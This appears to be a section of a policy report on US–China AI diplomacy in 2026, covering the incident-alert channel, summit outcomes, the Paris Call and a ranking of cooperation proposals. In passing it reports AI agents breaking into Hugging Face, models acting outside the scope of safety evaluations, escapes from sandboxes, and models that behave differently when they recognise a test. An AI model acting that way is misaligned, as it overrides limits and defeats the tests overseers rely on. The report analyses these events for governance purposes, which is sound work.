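In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and set up a channel for AI incidents, but they have published no rules for using the channel. In November six countries and ten companies signed a voluntary pledge, and the UN Secretary-General called for a global framework. These measures resemble the least demanding of the scientists' proposals, but there is no public evidence that governments got them from the scientists.

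### From Beijing to Shenzhen

The US and Chinese governments were planning talks before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. On 19 May, after President Trump's visit to Beijing, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman announced that Trump and President Xi had agreed to an official dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* notes that Washington made no matching announcement. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* reports that Trump and his Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, had only confirmed the agreement informally.

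The US proposed the channel on 20 September, when Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, met the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng at JPMorgan's headquarters in New York. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bessent wanted each government to notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to be national security events. The Chinese side did not say whether it accepted. The Hong Kong newspaper 信報 reports in *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談* that Bessent then told CNBC he wanted a hotline and protocols covering runaway agents and non-state actors.

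Xi made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. The White House announced the results late on 25 September, and the Chinese foreign ministry published its own list the next day. IANS's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the American text, and Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) gives the Chinese terms in English.

| | American proposal, 20 September | White House text | Chinese terms, in Xinhua's English |
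|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents | Those that threaten national security | "SI incidents" | "AI-related incidents" |
| What the governments do | Notify each other | Set up a "bilateral communication channel" | Set up a "communication channel" |
| The dialogue | Already begun, according to Bessent | "established" | "agreed to establish" |
| Its purpose | Not stated | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
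| Next round | In about two months | "by November 2026" | "in November" |

The main difference is that neither published text mentions notification. According to Stanciuc, Bessent had proposed that the governments notify each other of serious incidents, but he presented this as a channel for communication, not as anything like a treaty. A government that stayed silent about an incident would break no promise under either text, whereas the nuclear accident convention of 1986 obliges states to report accidents "forthwith".

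The two governments also use different names for the technology. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House said that both leaders had agreed to use it, but Xinhua's Chinese text uses the ordinary word for artificial intelligence. The difference is harmless as long as everyone knows that Trump means AI in general. But if a binding agreement used "SI", a lawyer could argue that an accident with an ordinary model was not an "SI incident".

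Bessent set out his agenda for the November round in a speech in New York on 10 November. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two sides to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping human judgement in command. He also wanted to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". The Chinese broadcaster 凤凰网 reports in *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能* (2026) that he hoped to build the warning channel with China, so the channel was apparently not yet working.

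### Did the November round take place?

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November and discussed AI. Neither government seems to have announced a separate session of the dialogue between their officials. IANS had taken the White House's "next exchange" to mean the leaders' own meeting, and if that is correct, the exchange took place.

The meeting between Xi and Trump produced little that both sides have confirmed. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026) reports that Xi called for coordination on AI's security risks and wanted AI always to remain under human control. Trump listed "super intelligence", farm products and energy as fields for cooperation. This Chinese account does not mention the incident channel.

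Bessent described a more specific result the next day. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he says the leaders agreed that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, but later in the interview he limits this to launching a "major military operation". A drone that picked its own target in a small raid would violate the first version but not the second. Xiong's account includes only Xi's general remark about human control. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports an agreement on "minimum guardrails", but no such agreement appears in Bessent's interview or the Chinese account.

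Trump and Xi plan to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

### What the channel's terms leave open

Two days before the Shenzhen meeting, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that nobody had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Bessent had said only that each side should be able to send prompt warnings about serious incidents involving its own models.

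**What counts as an incident?** Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a Chinese commentary, reports that CLTR, a British organisation, recorded 306 cases of AI systems out of control in July. That is about ten a day, so any definition of a "serious" incident has to exclude almost all of them. According to the commentary, the main unsettled question is who decides that an incident threatens national security. China insists on equal terms and would presumably object if Washington alone set the threshold.

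An incident from spring 2026 shows how hard it is to decide which AI errors governments should report to each other. According to a CNN report cited in the commentary, American military analysts used a chatbot that wrongly concluded that a Chinese cargo ship was carrying parts for nuclear weapons to Iran. Aircraft were in the air and special forces had assembled to board the ship before a senior analyst caught the mistake. China would want to know about such an error, but reporting it would require the United States to admit that it had nearly boarded a Chinese ship.

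The second event was a series of outages in November. *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI* (Tangermann, 2026) describes failures at banks, at Microsoft and in the National Security Agency's classified network, and a halt to flights across the United States. Bank executives and agency officials told Congress that the outages came from rushed software updates meant to fix security flaws before attackers could use AI to exploit them. *'A failure of implementation'* (Forlini, 2026) also traces some of the outages to faulty patches. No model had misbehaved, so under most definitions there was no AI incident to report. But an official watching banks and airports fail in the same month might well have suspected China, and would have had good reason to call. The channel would be more useful if either side could also use it to ask questions.

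The US Treasury leads for the United States, and the commentary notes that China has not said who would take the calls. It has many candidates. Officials from six Chinese ministries and party bodies attended the two governments' AI talks in Geneva in May 2024, according to the White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024). China's trade negotiators, who handle the subject now, were not among them.

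At the Geneva talks, the Americans sent technical experts and the Chinese sent political and foreign policy officials, so the discussion drifted into politics and trade, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*. In an emergency, a similar mismatch could leave engineers explaining technical evidence, such as the hash of a stolen model, to trade officials. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that both countries need institutions that can evaluate models, define thresholds and speak with authority. It estimates that the wider arrangements will take at least one to two years.

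The published terms set no deadline for reporting or explaining an incident. OpenAI needed 11 days to connect its agents to the attack on Hugging Face, so a deadline of a few hours could work only if it started when somebody discovered the cause. The governments might therefore need two deadlines, one for reporting that something is wrong and another for explaining it.

Neither government has promised to reply to a warning, share evidence, stop a model or delete a copy of one. Bessent's description covers only warnings about a country's own models. If Chinese engineers found an American model on servers in Guizhou, as in the invented incident, China would have no duty to call.

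Two presidents agreed to the channel, which gives it far more authority than any scientist could give a proposal. Unlike the dialogue texts, though, their agreement includes almost no practical detail.

### Does a channel need trust?

Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), told Lim and Kok that the American proposal "acknowledges the existence of shared vulnerabilities" and does not require the two countries to trust each other. With named contacts, a way of classifying incidents and an emergency procedure, officials could establish facts and intentions early in a crisis, when the danger of miscalculation is greatest. CISS writes in a text on AI risks that one side could easily mistake a cyber incident involving AI for deliberate escalation.

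George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, disagrees about whether trust or substance comes first. He expects substance "only after mutual trust is built", although he considers the September meeting a success.

Sun is probably right about incidents that the other side can already see. A government whose agents have shut down a foreign power station gains little from silence and may avoid retaliation by calling first. His argument is weaker for incidents still hidden. A laboratory that reported a dangerous flaw in widely used software would give a rival the means to exploit it. Near misses inside a company are similar, since the rival might never learn of them otherwise. The sender of such a warning would need some confidence that the receiver will not misuse the information.

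Earlier lines have a discouraging record. Lim and Kok recall that American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts in 1999 after American aircraft mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, told them that both countries could easily set up an alert system, but he doubts that they will use it well. He also notes that the system does not involve companies, a serious omission because the first people to know about an incident will usually work for one.

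### The Paris Call and the UN appeal

The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that six countries, including France and Canada, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security of 9 November, together with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The signatories promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to use outside testing "where appropriate", which lets a signatory decide that outside testing is not needed. They set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

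On 23 November the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called on countries to develop, within a year, a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). His appeal is not binding, and Trump's opposition to global regulation of AI was already an obstacle. Trump had spoken against such regulation in Shenzhen four days earlier, as EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports.

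### Which proposals did governments take up?

The table matches each measure with the closest proposal from the expert dialogues. A match shows only that the two are similar, not that one led to the other.

| Measure | Closest proposal | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| US–China incident channel | Incident reporting by national authorities (Venice) | A duty to report, tripwires and a contingency plan |
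| US–China dialogue | A special American and Chinese responsibility to coordinate (London) | Any agreed task beyond exchanging views |
| Exchange of testing methods, on Bessent's agenda | National capacity to evaluate models (London) | Thresholds that make testing compulsory |
| Human involvement in military decisions, in Bessent's account | None among the IDAIS red lines; closest to the subject of the Brookings–Tsinghua group | A text published by both governments |
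| Paris Call | Outside audits (Oxford); sharing signs of attacks (London) | Deadlines, common limits, and the two leading AI powers |
| Guterres's appeal | An international body for standards and checks (Shanghai) | Agreement by any government |

These measures leave out more of the proposals than they include. Governments did not set a red line on what a model may do, register models or training runs, require safety cases, or agree on any way to check each other's claims. They also did not adopt the proposals to shut down a dangerous system's copies, delay the release of models with strong hacking skills, or make companies spend a third of their research budgets on safety. EU and California laws that predate the incidents overlap with some of these proposals.

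The most surprising omission from the measures governments adopted was DNA-synthesis screening, which experts from both East and West had asked for twice in the first four months of 2026. The most likely reason is that the year's incidents were about software. After Chernobyl, too, governments mostly dealt with the kind of accident they had just seen.

Trump and Xi agreed on a channel ten weeks after the disclosure of the Hugging Face attack. That is about half the five months between Chernobyl and the adoption of the notification convention in 1986. But their agreement was little more than a sentence, while the convention was a treaty with a list of data to share.

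### Did the dialogues have any influence?

No official statement about the September agreement credits IDAIS or any other expert dialogue. Zhang Ya-Qin's claim that governments have used the IDAIS statements as a reference is too general to show a link. Several other explanations have better support.

The governments may have been continuing their own earlier talks. Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2023 that their experts should meet, which led to the Geneva talks, and a year later they agreed in Peru to keep AI out of the command of nuclear weapons. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, says in *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) that he told Trump's incoming team to "pick up that dialogue". His account is direct testimony that an idea passed from one person to another, but both were in government.

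Fear of new models is another plausible cause. Before the May summit, the Carnegie Endowment (2026) pointed to AI models that had found security flaws experts had missed for decades, and to Bessent's warning about large attacks on American banks. That fear would explain why a finance minister took charge of AI diplomacy.

China and the US added AI to their existing trade talks. China's commerce ministry described the September session as the first AI dialogue "under the China-US economic and trade consultation mechanism", according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). The officials already met regularly, and adding a topic is much easier than creating a new forum.

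Military hotlines offered a model for the channel itself. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the two governments agreed at the same summit to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces. Because officials were already working on one crisis line, they did not need scientists to suggest another.

The incidents probably helped, though it is hard to say which mattered more. Bessent discussed the Hugging Face incident in the same interview as the hotline, and blamed OpenAI's management rather than its agents. The Chinese commentary attributes more influence to the cargo ship, because CNN published that story on 18 September, two days before the talks. But neither government has connected the story to the talks. Reuters had reported before CNN's story that Bessent would lead AI talks around the time of Xi's visit, according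 to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*, so the story cannot have caused the meeting. At most it may have influenced what the officials discussed.

The best evidence that the dialogues had an effect is a change in China's position. In Geneva in 2024, the Chinese delegation dismissed American worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical and raised export controls instead. By November 2026, Xi was asking for AI to remain under human control. In the years between, Chinese scientists signed statements about this danger and presented them to senior officials. However, those years also brought much stronger models and a real case of agents out of control, either of which could have changed minds in Beijing without the dialogues.

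A second possible route is through the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, the American organisation that Bessent addressed on 10 November. In October 2025 it had published a consensus from its own expert dialogue. Both sides recognised that AI poses "systemic risks that no single country can address alone" (National Committee on U.S.-China Relations (2025)). Bessent's message was similar, but he was speaking at the committee's sixtieth anniversary dinner, and nothing shows that he had read the document.

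Borrowed proposals can often be recognised in the final text, like the list of data in the nuclear convention, which came from the 1985 guidelines. The September agreement is too short to contain anything as distinctive as that list, and it includes none of the dialogues' more unusual ideas, such as tripwires. But officials who had taken an idea from an expert dialogue would have little reason to say so, because these dialogues offer governments what Edelman called "total deniability".

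## Which of these terms could Washington and Beijing accept?

Washington and Beijing would probably both accept incident warnings and joint work against criminals and terrorists who misuse AI. Neither would let an international body enforce rules on its own developers. Whether they accepted the other proposals would depend largely on what each government had to show its rival and whether it thought the rule would help the other side get ahead.

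### What each government wants

President Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November that AI was "almost completely good" but had "some bad elements" that needed careful management. IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026) quotes him as opposing "any form of robust regulation". Anadolu Agency's Turkish version, *Trump, Çin'deki APEC Zirvesi'nde yapay zekaya yönelik "küreselci düzenlemeye" karşı çıktı* (2026), says he opposed "globalist" regulation. A negotiator would want to know which word he used, because a president who objects only to global rules could still accept national ones.

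The US president's domestic AI policy is mostly voluntary. According to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026), his executive order of 2 June created a classified process for deciding which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before release. The order expressly rules out mandatory licensing or approval.

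The US also wants to stay ahead of China in AI. Treasury Secretary Bessent said on 20 November that a technological lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were using, according to AsiaOne. Four days earlier, the Commerce Department had tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad.

China prefers to work through the United Nations. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023 supports talks within the UN on an international institution for AI and opposes exclusive groups that hold back other countries' AI development. In July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish a World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed and wants to host in Shanghai. No Western country joined, and some participants at a Brookings meeting that month thought it offered more show than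 commitment.

Beijing objects most strongly to proposals that would keep it behind. In a September essay, Anthropic's Amodei called for slower AI development worldwide, but also for the US to slow China by keeping its chip restrictions. ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026) reports that China's foreign ministry condemned "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition". The state-run *Global Times* called the essay a "Cold War playbook".

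China has long resisted formal nuclear arms talks on the grounds that its arsenal is far smaller than those of the US and Russia (Renshaw and Hunnicutt, 2026, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*). A general pause in AI development would similarly freeze the American lead. An equal cap on the size of training runs might suit China better because American companies would reach it first, but Washington would probably refuse it for the same reason.

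The gap between Chinese and American AI models may be closing. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) cites an October estimate by Bloomberg Intelligence that the top Chinese models scored about 3% below their American rivals on benchmarks, compared with 9% in May and 15% earlier in the year. Benchmarks can miss large differences in practical ability. But if China did catch up, it would have less reason to fear rules that keep both countries at their current level.

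### The copying dispute

On 8 September, two weeks before President Xi's visit to Washington, the US government accused Chinese companies of maliciously copying American AI technology, according to Reuters' *US accuses Chinese AI firms of ‘malicious’ copying of AI technology* (2026). American agencies said the companies were using distillation (training a model on a stronger one's answers) on an "industrial scale".

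China's commerce ministry called the accusation groundless the next day. In *China firmly opposes US groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), the ministry also defends distillation as a common and neutral technique that American companies use too. It disputed the charge of wrongdoing much more clearly than it denied the practice. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) reports that the ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies. Beijing had itself accused American companies in July of training their models on Chinese examples, according to AFP's *Beijing Accuses US AI Firms of Training Models on Chinese Examples* (2026).

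The dispute did not prevent the September agreement on an incident channel, partly because the agreement did not require companies to show anyone their models. The dispute would be a much bigger problem for any proposal that required companies to do so.

### Seven proposals, from easiest to hardest

The ranking below is a judgement about late 2026, based on the assumption that each government accepts a measure only if it expects to gain more than it reveals or gives up.

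| Proposal | What the governments would gain | What they would reveal | What they would give up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Incident warnings | Less risk of mistaking an accident for an attack | Weaknesses in their companies' models | The option of staying silent |
| 2. Joint action against non-state misuse | Fewer attacks by criminals and terrorists | Some of what their intelligence agencies can detect | Little, unless it includes delays for open models |
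| 3. National registration | Knowledge of their own leading models | Nothing to each other, unless they exchange lists | US: its voluntary approach. China: its exemption for models not offered to the public |
| 4. Mutual recognition of safety cases | One review of a model instead of two | How safeguards work and where they fail | The final say on which models are safe at home |
| 5. Market access tied to an international audit | Leverage over countries with weak rules | How well their regulators work | Some control over trade and AI law |
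| 6. Chip-based checks | Evidence that does not rest on the other side's word | Where chips are and what they run | US: some secrecy about its data centres. China: some independence from American technology |
| 7. A body with enforcement powers | A way to stop the other side from cheating | Much of the above | Final control over their own developers |

**Incident warnings** come first because the two presidents have already agreed on a channel, although its terms are sparse. Both countries also have incidents to report. The German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* (2026) lists Kimi-K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, with models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among those that acted outside the intended scope of a safety evaluation in 2026. If only American models had done this, China would have received information through the channel without giving any.

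A government that reports a weakness still takes a risk. Jeannette Chu, a former American diplomat in Beijing, supports the talks because they show Washington how China's AI is progressing. In *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026), she asks whether Americans want to lose the ability to understand what China's vulnerabilities are, "much less how to exploit" them. This is a good argument for persuading sceptics in Washington, but a Chinese official who read it would probably share less.

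Kyle Chan of Brookings suggests a way around this called "selective sharing", in which the governments would start with limited information, some of it already public, and add to it over time. Zhou Bo of Tsinghua wants clear conditions for when one side should contact the other, according to China Daily's *Experts see scope for China-US cooperation on AI risks* (2026). The easiest condition to accept would be an incident whose effects had already crossed a border, since the other side might find out anyway.

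**Joint action against non-state misuse** most clearly serves both governments' interests. Neither wants a terrorist group to obtain a biological weapon, and Edelman told the Brookings podcast that the Chinese participants in his dialogue also raised this danger. Cooperation against drugs and online fraud offers a precedent, and Xinhua reports that Xi said in Shenzhen it had produced good results. DNA-synthesis screening would be a sensible start because it reveals nothing about anyone's AI models.

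Terms on cyberattacks are harder to agree on, because American officials might have to show how they had detected a criminal group in order to warn China about it, and some hackers work for both criminals and governments. The release delays that the London signatories wanted would affect open models most. China would give up more than the United States, because it relies on cheap open models to spread its technology abroad. But Washington may not push for delays either, because Bessent wants more American open models to compete with China's.

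**National registration** would require the least trust, since each government would collect information only from its own developers. It ranks third because of politics in Washington, where Trump has so far preferred voluntary arrangements and would have to accept a legal duty. Still, a duty to register is much less demanding than a licence, and the classified process for choosing covered models may already give officials part of a registry. China would need to extend its filing rules to models that companies use only internally, which is probably easier because it already requires companies to file their algorithms.

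**Mutual recognition of safety cases** would go further than the Venice proposal. American regulators would accept a safety case for a Chinese model if Chinese auditors had approved it, and Chinese regulators would do the same for American models. A useful safety case describes which attacks on a model succeeded and how its safeguards work. After the September accusation, few American companies would send those details to Beijing. They would also gain little from Chinese recognition, because Anthropic and OpenAI both restrict access to their models in China. The two governments could more easily agree on what a safety case should contain, and leave each regulator to judge its own country's models.

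The Beijing signatories proposed restricting **market access** for countries that ignore the red lines. International auditors would check whether a country's AI rules met a common standard. If the rules fell short, other countries would close their markets to its AI systems. The idea is attractive because it needs no world police force, and companies that want to export would press their own government to pass the audit.

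At present, both the US and China might fail the standard. If it included mandatory registration, as the same signatories wanted, American federal rules would not meet it because they are voluntary, and Chinese rules would not because they exempt models not offered to the public. Each government would therefore be voting to let others shut out its own companies. The threat of being shut out would also be weak between the two countries, because the leading American developers already stay out of China and American companies can download Chinese open models without buying anything. The threat would work best on a third country with weak rules, if the US and China had both met the standard.

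**Chip-based checks** could provide better evidence than any of the easier measures, but they would bring the chip dispute into the safety talks. Washington kept export controls out of its September proposal, as Stanciuc notes, and this probably helped make agreement possible. China would worry that a chip able to report on its work to American inspectors could also be used to spy on China or shut down its computing. China is also becoming less dependent on American chips. Nvidia's H200 is the most advanced chip China can buy under licence, and Bessent says Chinese customers have ordered few while China develops its own. Checks built only into American chips would therefore miss a growing share of Chinese computing.

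The US would also have to make concessions, since Beijing would want American data centres to produce the same signed records of their work as Chinese ones. If Washington sees its lead in AI as its best defence, it would be reluctant to show how it uses the computers behind that lead.

**An enforcement body** comes last because both governments would lose the final decision over a technology they consider vital to their security. China supports a UN institution but might not accept orders from one. Edelman reports that people at a UN conference in Geneva wanted an equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency for AI, but he thinks international organisations might struggle even more than governments to keep up with AI. The agency is also a weaker model than it may appear, because it refers serious breaches to the UN Security Council, where the US and China can each veto action against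 themselves, as the US and the Soviet Union could in 1958.

### What could rivals study together?

Joint research is easiest when it makes a system safer without making it more capable. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment suggests technical exchanges on testing for loss of control and on testing models that may behave differently when they recognise a test. He also asks how to keep models from escaping "sandboxes", the closed environments in which developers test them. Both countries need an answer after the escapes of 2026, and sharing a sandbox's design would reveal little about how to train the model inside it.

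These exchanges carry risks, because a developer who knows exactly how a test works can train a model to pass it, and an attacker can study a sandbox for flaws. The two sides could reduce these risks by practising on open models that anyone can download. They could compare methods on the same Chinese or American model without having to reveal anything about their private ones.

Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*, similarly distinguish sensitive from less sensitive work. They belong to CISS, the Tsinghua centre that runs the dialogue with Brookings. Sun proposes common ways to classify and assess risks such as loss of control and terrorist misuse. On military AI, he recommends extending principles both governments already accept and advises against rushing into technical cooperation.

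James Lewis of the Center for European Policy Analysis, who has negotiated with China, also favours principles, standards and guidelines. Asked whether arms control suited AI at this stage, he said "the short answer is no", because the two sides see the risks differently and lack the data for such negotiations. The Geneva experts of 1958 also had little data, but they agreed on what a nuclear explosion was.

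From least to most sensitive, a list of joint topics might run as follows:

1. Definitions of terms and categories of incident
2. Test methods, tried out on open models
3. Sandbox design
4. Records of past incidents
5. Safeguards on private models and the attacks that defeated them

The governments could probably start on the first three soon. Records of past incidents would help set the terms of a warning channel, but companies would want to remove anything that helped a competitor. Details of the safeguards on private models would be almost as hard to share as safety cases.

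### How a dialogue subject became official text

Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed in Peru on 16 November 2024 that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This is the best precedent for the AI proposals because experts had discussed the subject before the governments agreed on it.

The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue began in October 2019 and had held 14 rounds by June 2026. Each side published research reports, including three on what AI terms mean. This work matters because two governments cannot agree on "human control" if they use the words differently. In May 2024 another group of unofficial experts met in Thailand. DefenseScoop (2024) quotes Jack Shanahan, a retired American general who was involved, on why such meetings should cover AI in nuclear command and control.

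But officials were already working on the same idea. Before the Geneva talks of May 2024, the US had pressed China and Russia to promise that only humans would decide to use nuclear weapons, according to TechCentral's *US, China to discuss AI risks amid nuclear war fears* (2024). The talks did not settle the question. Each side mainly used them to complain, the Americans about China's misuse of AI and the Chinese about American restrictions (Keaten and Chan, *In first AI dialogue, US cites ‘misuse’ of AI by China*, 2024). A week later, Harjani's *Parsing the Inaugural China-US AI Talks* (2024) suggested human control of nuclear weapons as a subject for future rounds.

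China was still refusing to commit to human control that summer. GZERO Media's *China's nuclear noncommitment* quotes Tarun Chhabra, a White House official, who described human control as long-standing American policy and wanted every country to adopt it. Beijing accepted the principle within months. The American position therefore did not come from the experts, and no public record shows that they changed China's, though they may have helped Chinese officials see that the promise would require little of them. Even in his own account of the agreement, Sun credits the two presidents and claims no role for the dialogue.

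The statement includes no way to verify compliance. Neither country would let inspectors into its nuclear command system, and an inspector who got in could not easily tell how much a commander relied on a computer's advice. Two weeks after the Peru meeting, experts from the five recognised nuclear powers met in Geneva to discuss how to make the principle work. Strategic Foresight Group's *Roundtable on AI-NC3 Interface*, which describes the process, says that AI systems are not "predictable, reliable or verifiable".

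It also leaves a large gap. Suppose an AI system warns a president that missiles will land in ten minutes. If the president orders a counter-attack, a human has made the decision, even if the warning was false and there was no time to check it. Sun considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic. He proposes instead that the two sides break the process of using nuclear weapons into steps and look for the risks in each. He was still proposing this in 2026, a year and a half after the statement.

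### Does vague wording help?

Because the nuclear statement was a short principle, two presidents could approve it without first agreeing on which computers it covered, and later officials could build on it. In Bessent's account of the Shenzhen meeting, the principle extends to major military operations in general. Before the September summit, Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University argued similarly that a formal agreement might be nearly impossible, but that Trump and Xi needed only to create "political space" by acknowledging that AI threatens both countries.

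The argument against vague wording is that it only postpones the dispute, as the word "can" did in the Geneva plan of 1958. A short principle may also replace the harder agreement. In Shenzhen, the leaders of the US, China and Russia declared that nobody must ever fight a nuclear war and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but set no timetable. Vladimir Putin said the declaration set no ambitious goals and would not force countries to comply, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

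Which argument is right depends on what the rule is for. Human control of nuclear weapons is a promise about a country's own conduct, and both governments already had good reasons not to let a machine start a war. They could keep that promise without agreeing on its exact meaning. An incident warning, however, requires officials on both sides to act on the same understanding within hours. If one side thinks a "serious" incident means deaths and the other thinks it means a stolen model, one government may not give a warning that the other expects.

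A vague sentence on red lines could be worth signing soon after a crisis, as long as the governments also set a date for defining its terms. For incident warnings, they would do better to agree on only three or four specific triggers.

### Who is missing from the talks?

Companies built the leading AI systems and hold most of the evidence about them, but they are not part of the official dialogue. Edelman points out that "intergovernmental" generally means "companies are not invited", and that civil society is not invited either. Nuclear negotiators could manage without companies because governments owned the bombs, but no state has a monopoly on AI.

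There are reasons to keep AI companies out of the talks. Anthropic and OpenAI want to cooperate with China on safety, but they also argue that American security depends on staying ahead of China, so Beijing would see them as parties to the rivalry. A company might also try to write rules that suited its own products. A reasonable compromise would be for each government to bring its developers' engineers into technical sessions and to name a contact at each company who must report incidents to that government.

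The US already has some links of this kind. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation has testing agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, though it is unclear whether the agreements are connected to the 30-day access that Trump's order created. The IDAIS meetings have also included developers, including Zhipu AI and ByteDance.

The US–China channel also leaves out other countries, such as Brazil and India, even though an escaped AI system could run on servers there. Their governments may also want different things from an agreement. In consultations for the UN's AI dialogue in July 2026, governments ranked help with building AI capacity first, while nearly every other group ranked safety first. Sun insists that cooperation between the two leading powers is not meant to create a "G2" that decides for everyone else. US and Chinese officials could support that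 claim without giving up much by sending incident warnings to any country whose networks an escaped model had reached.
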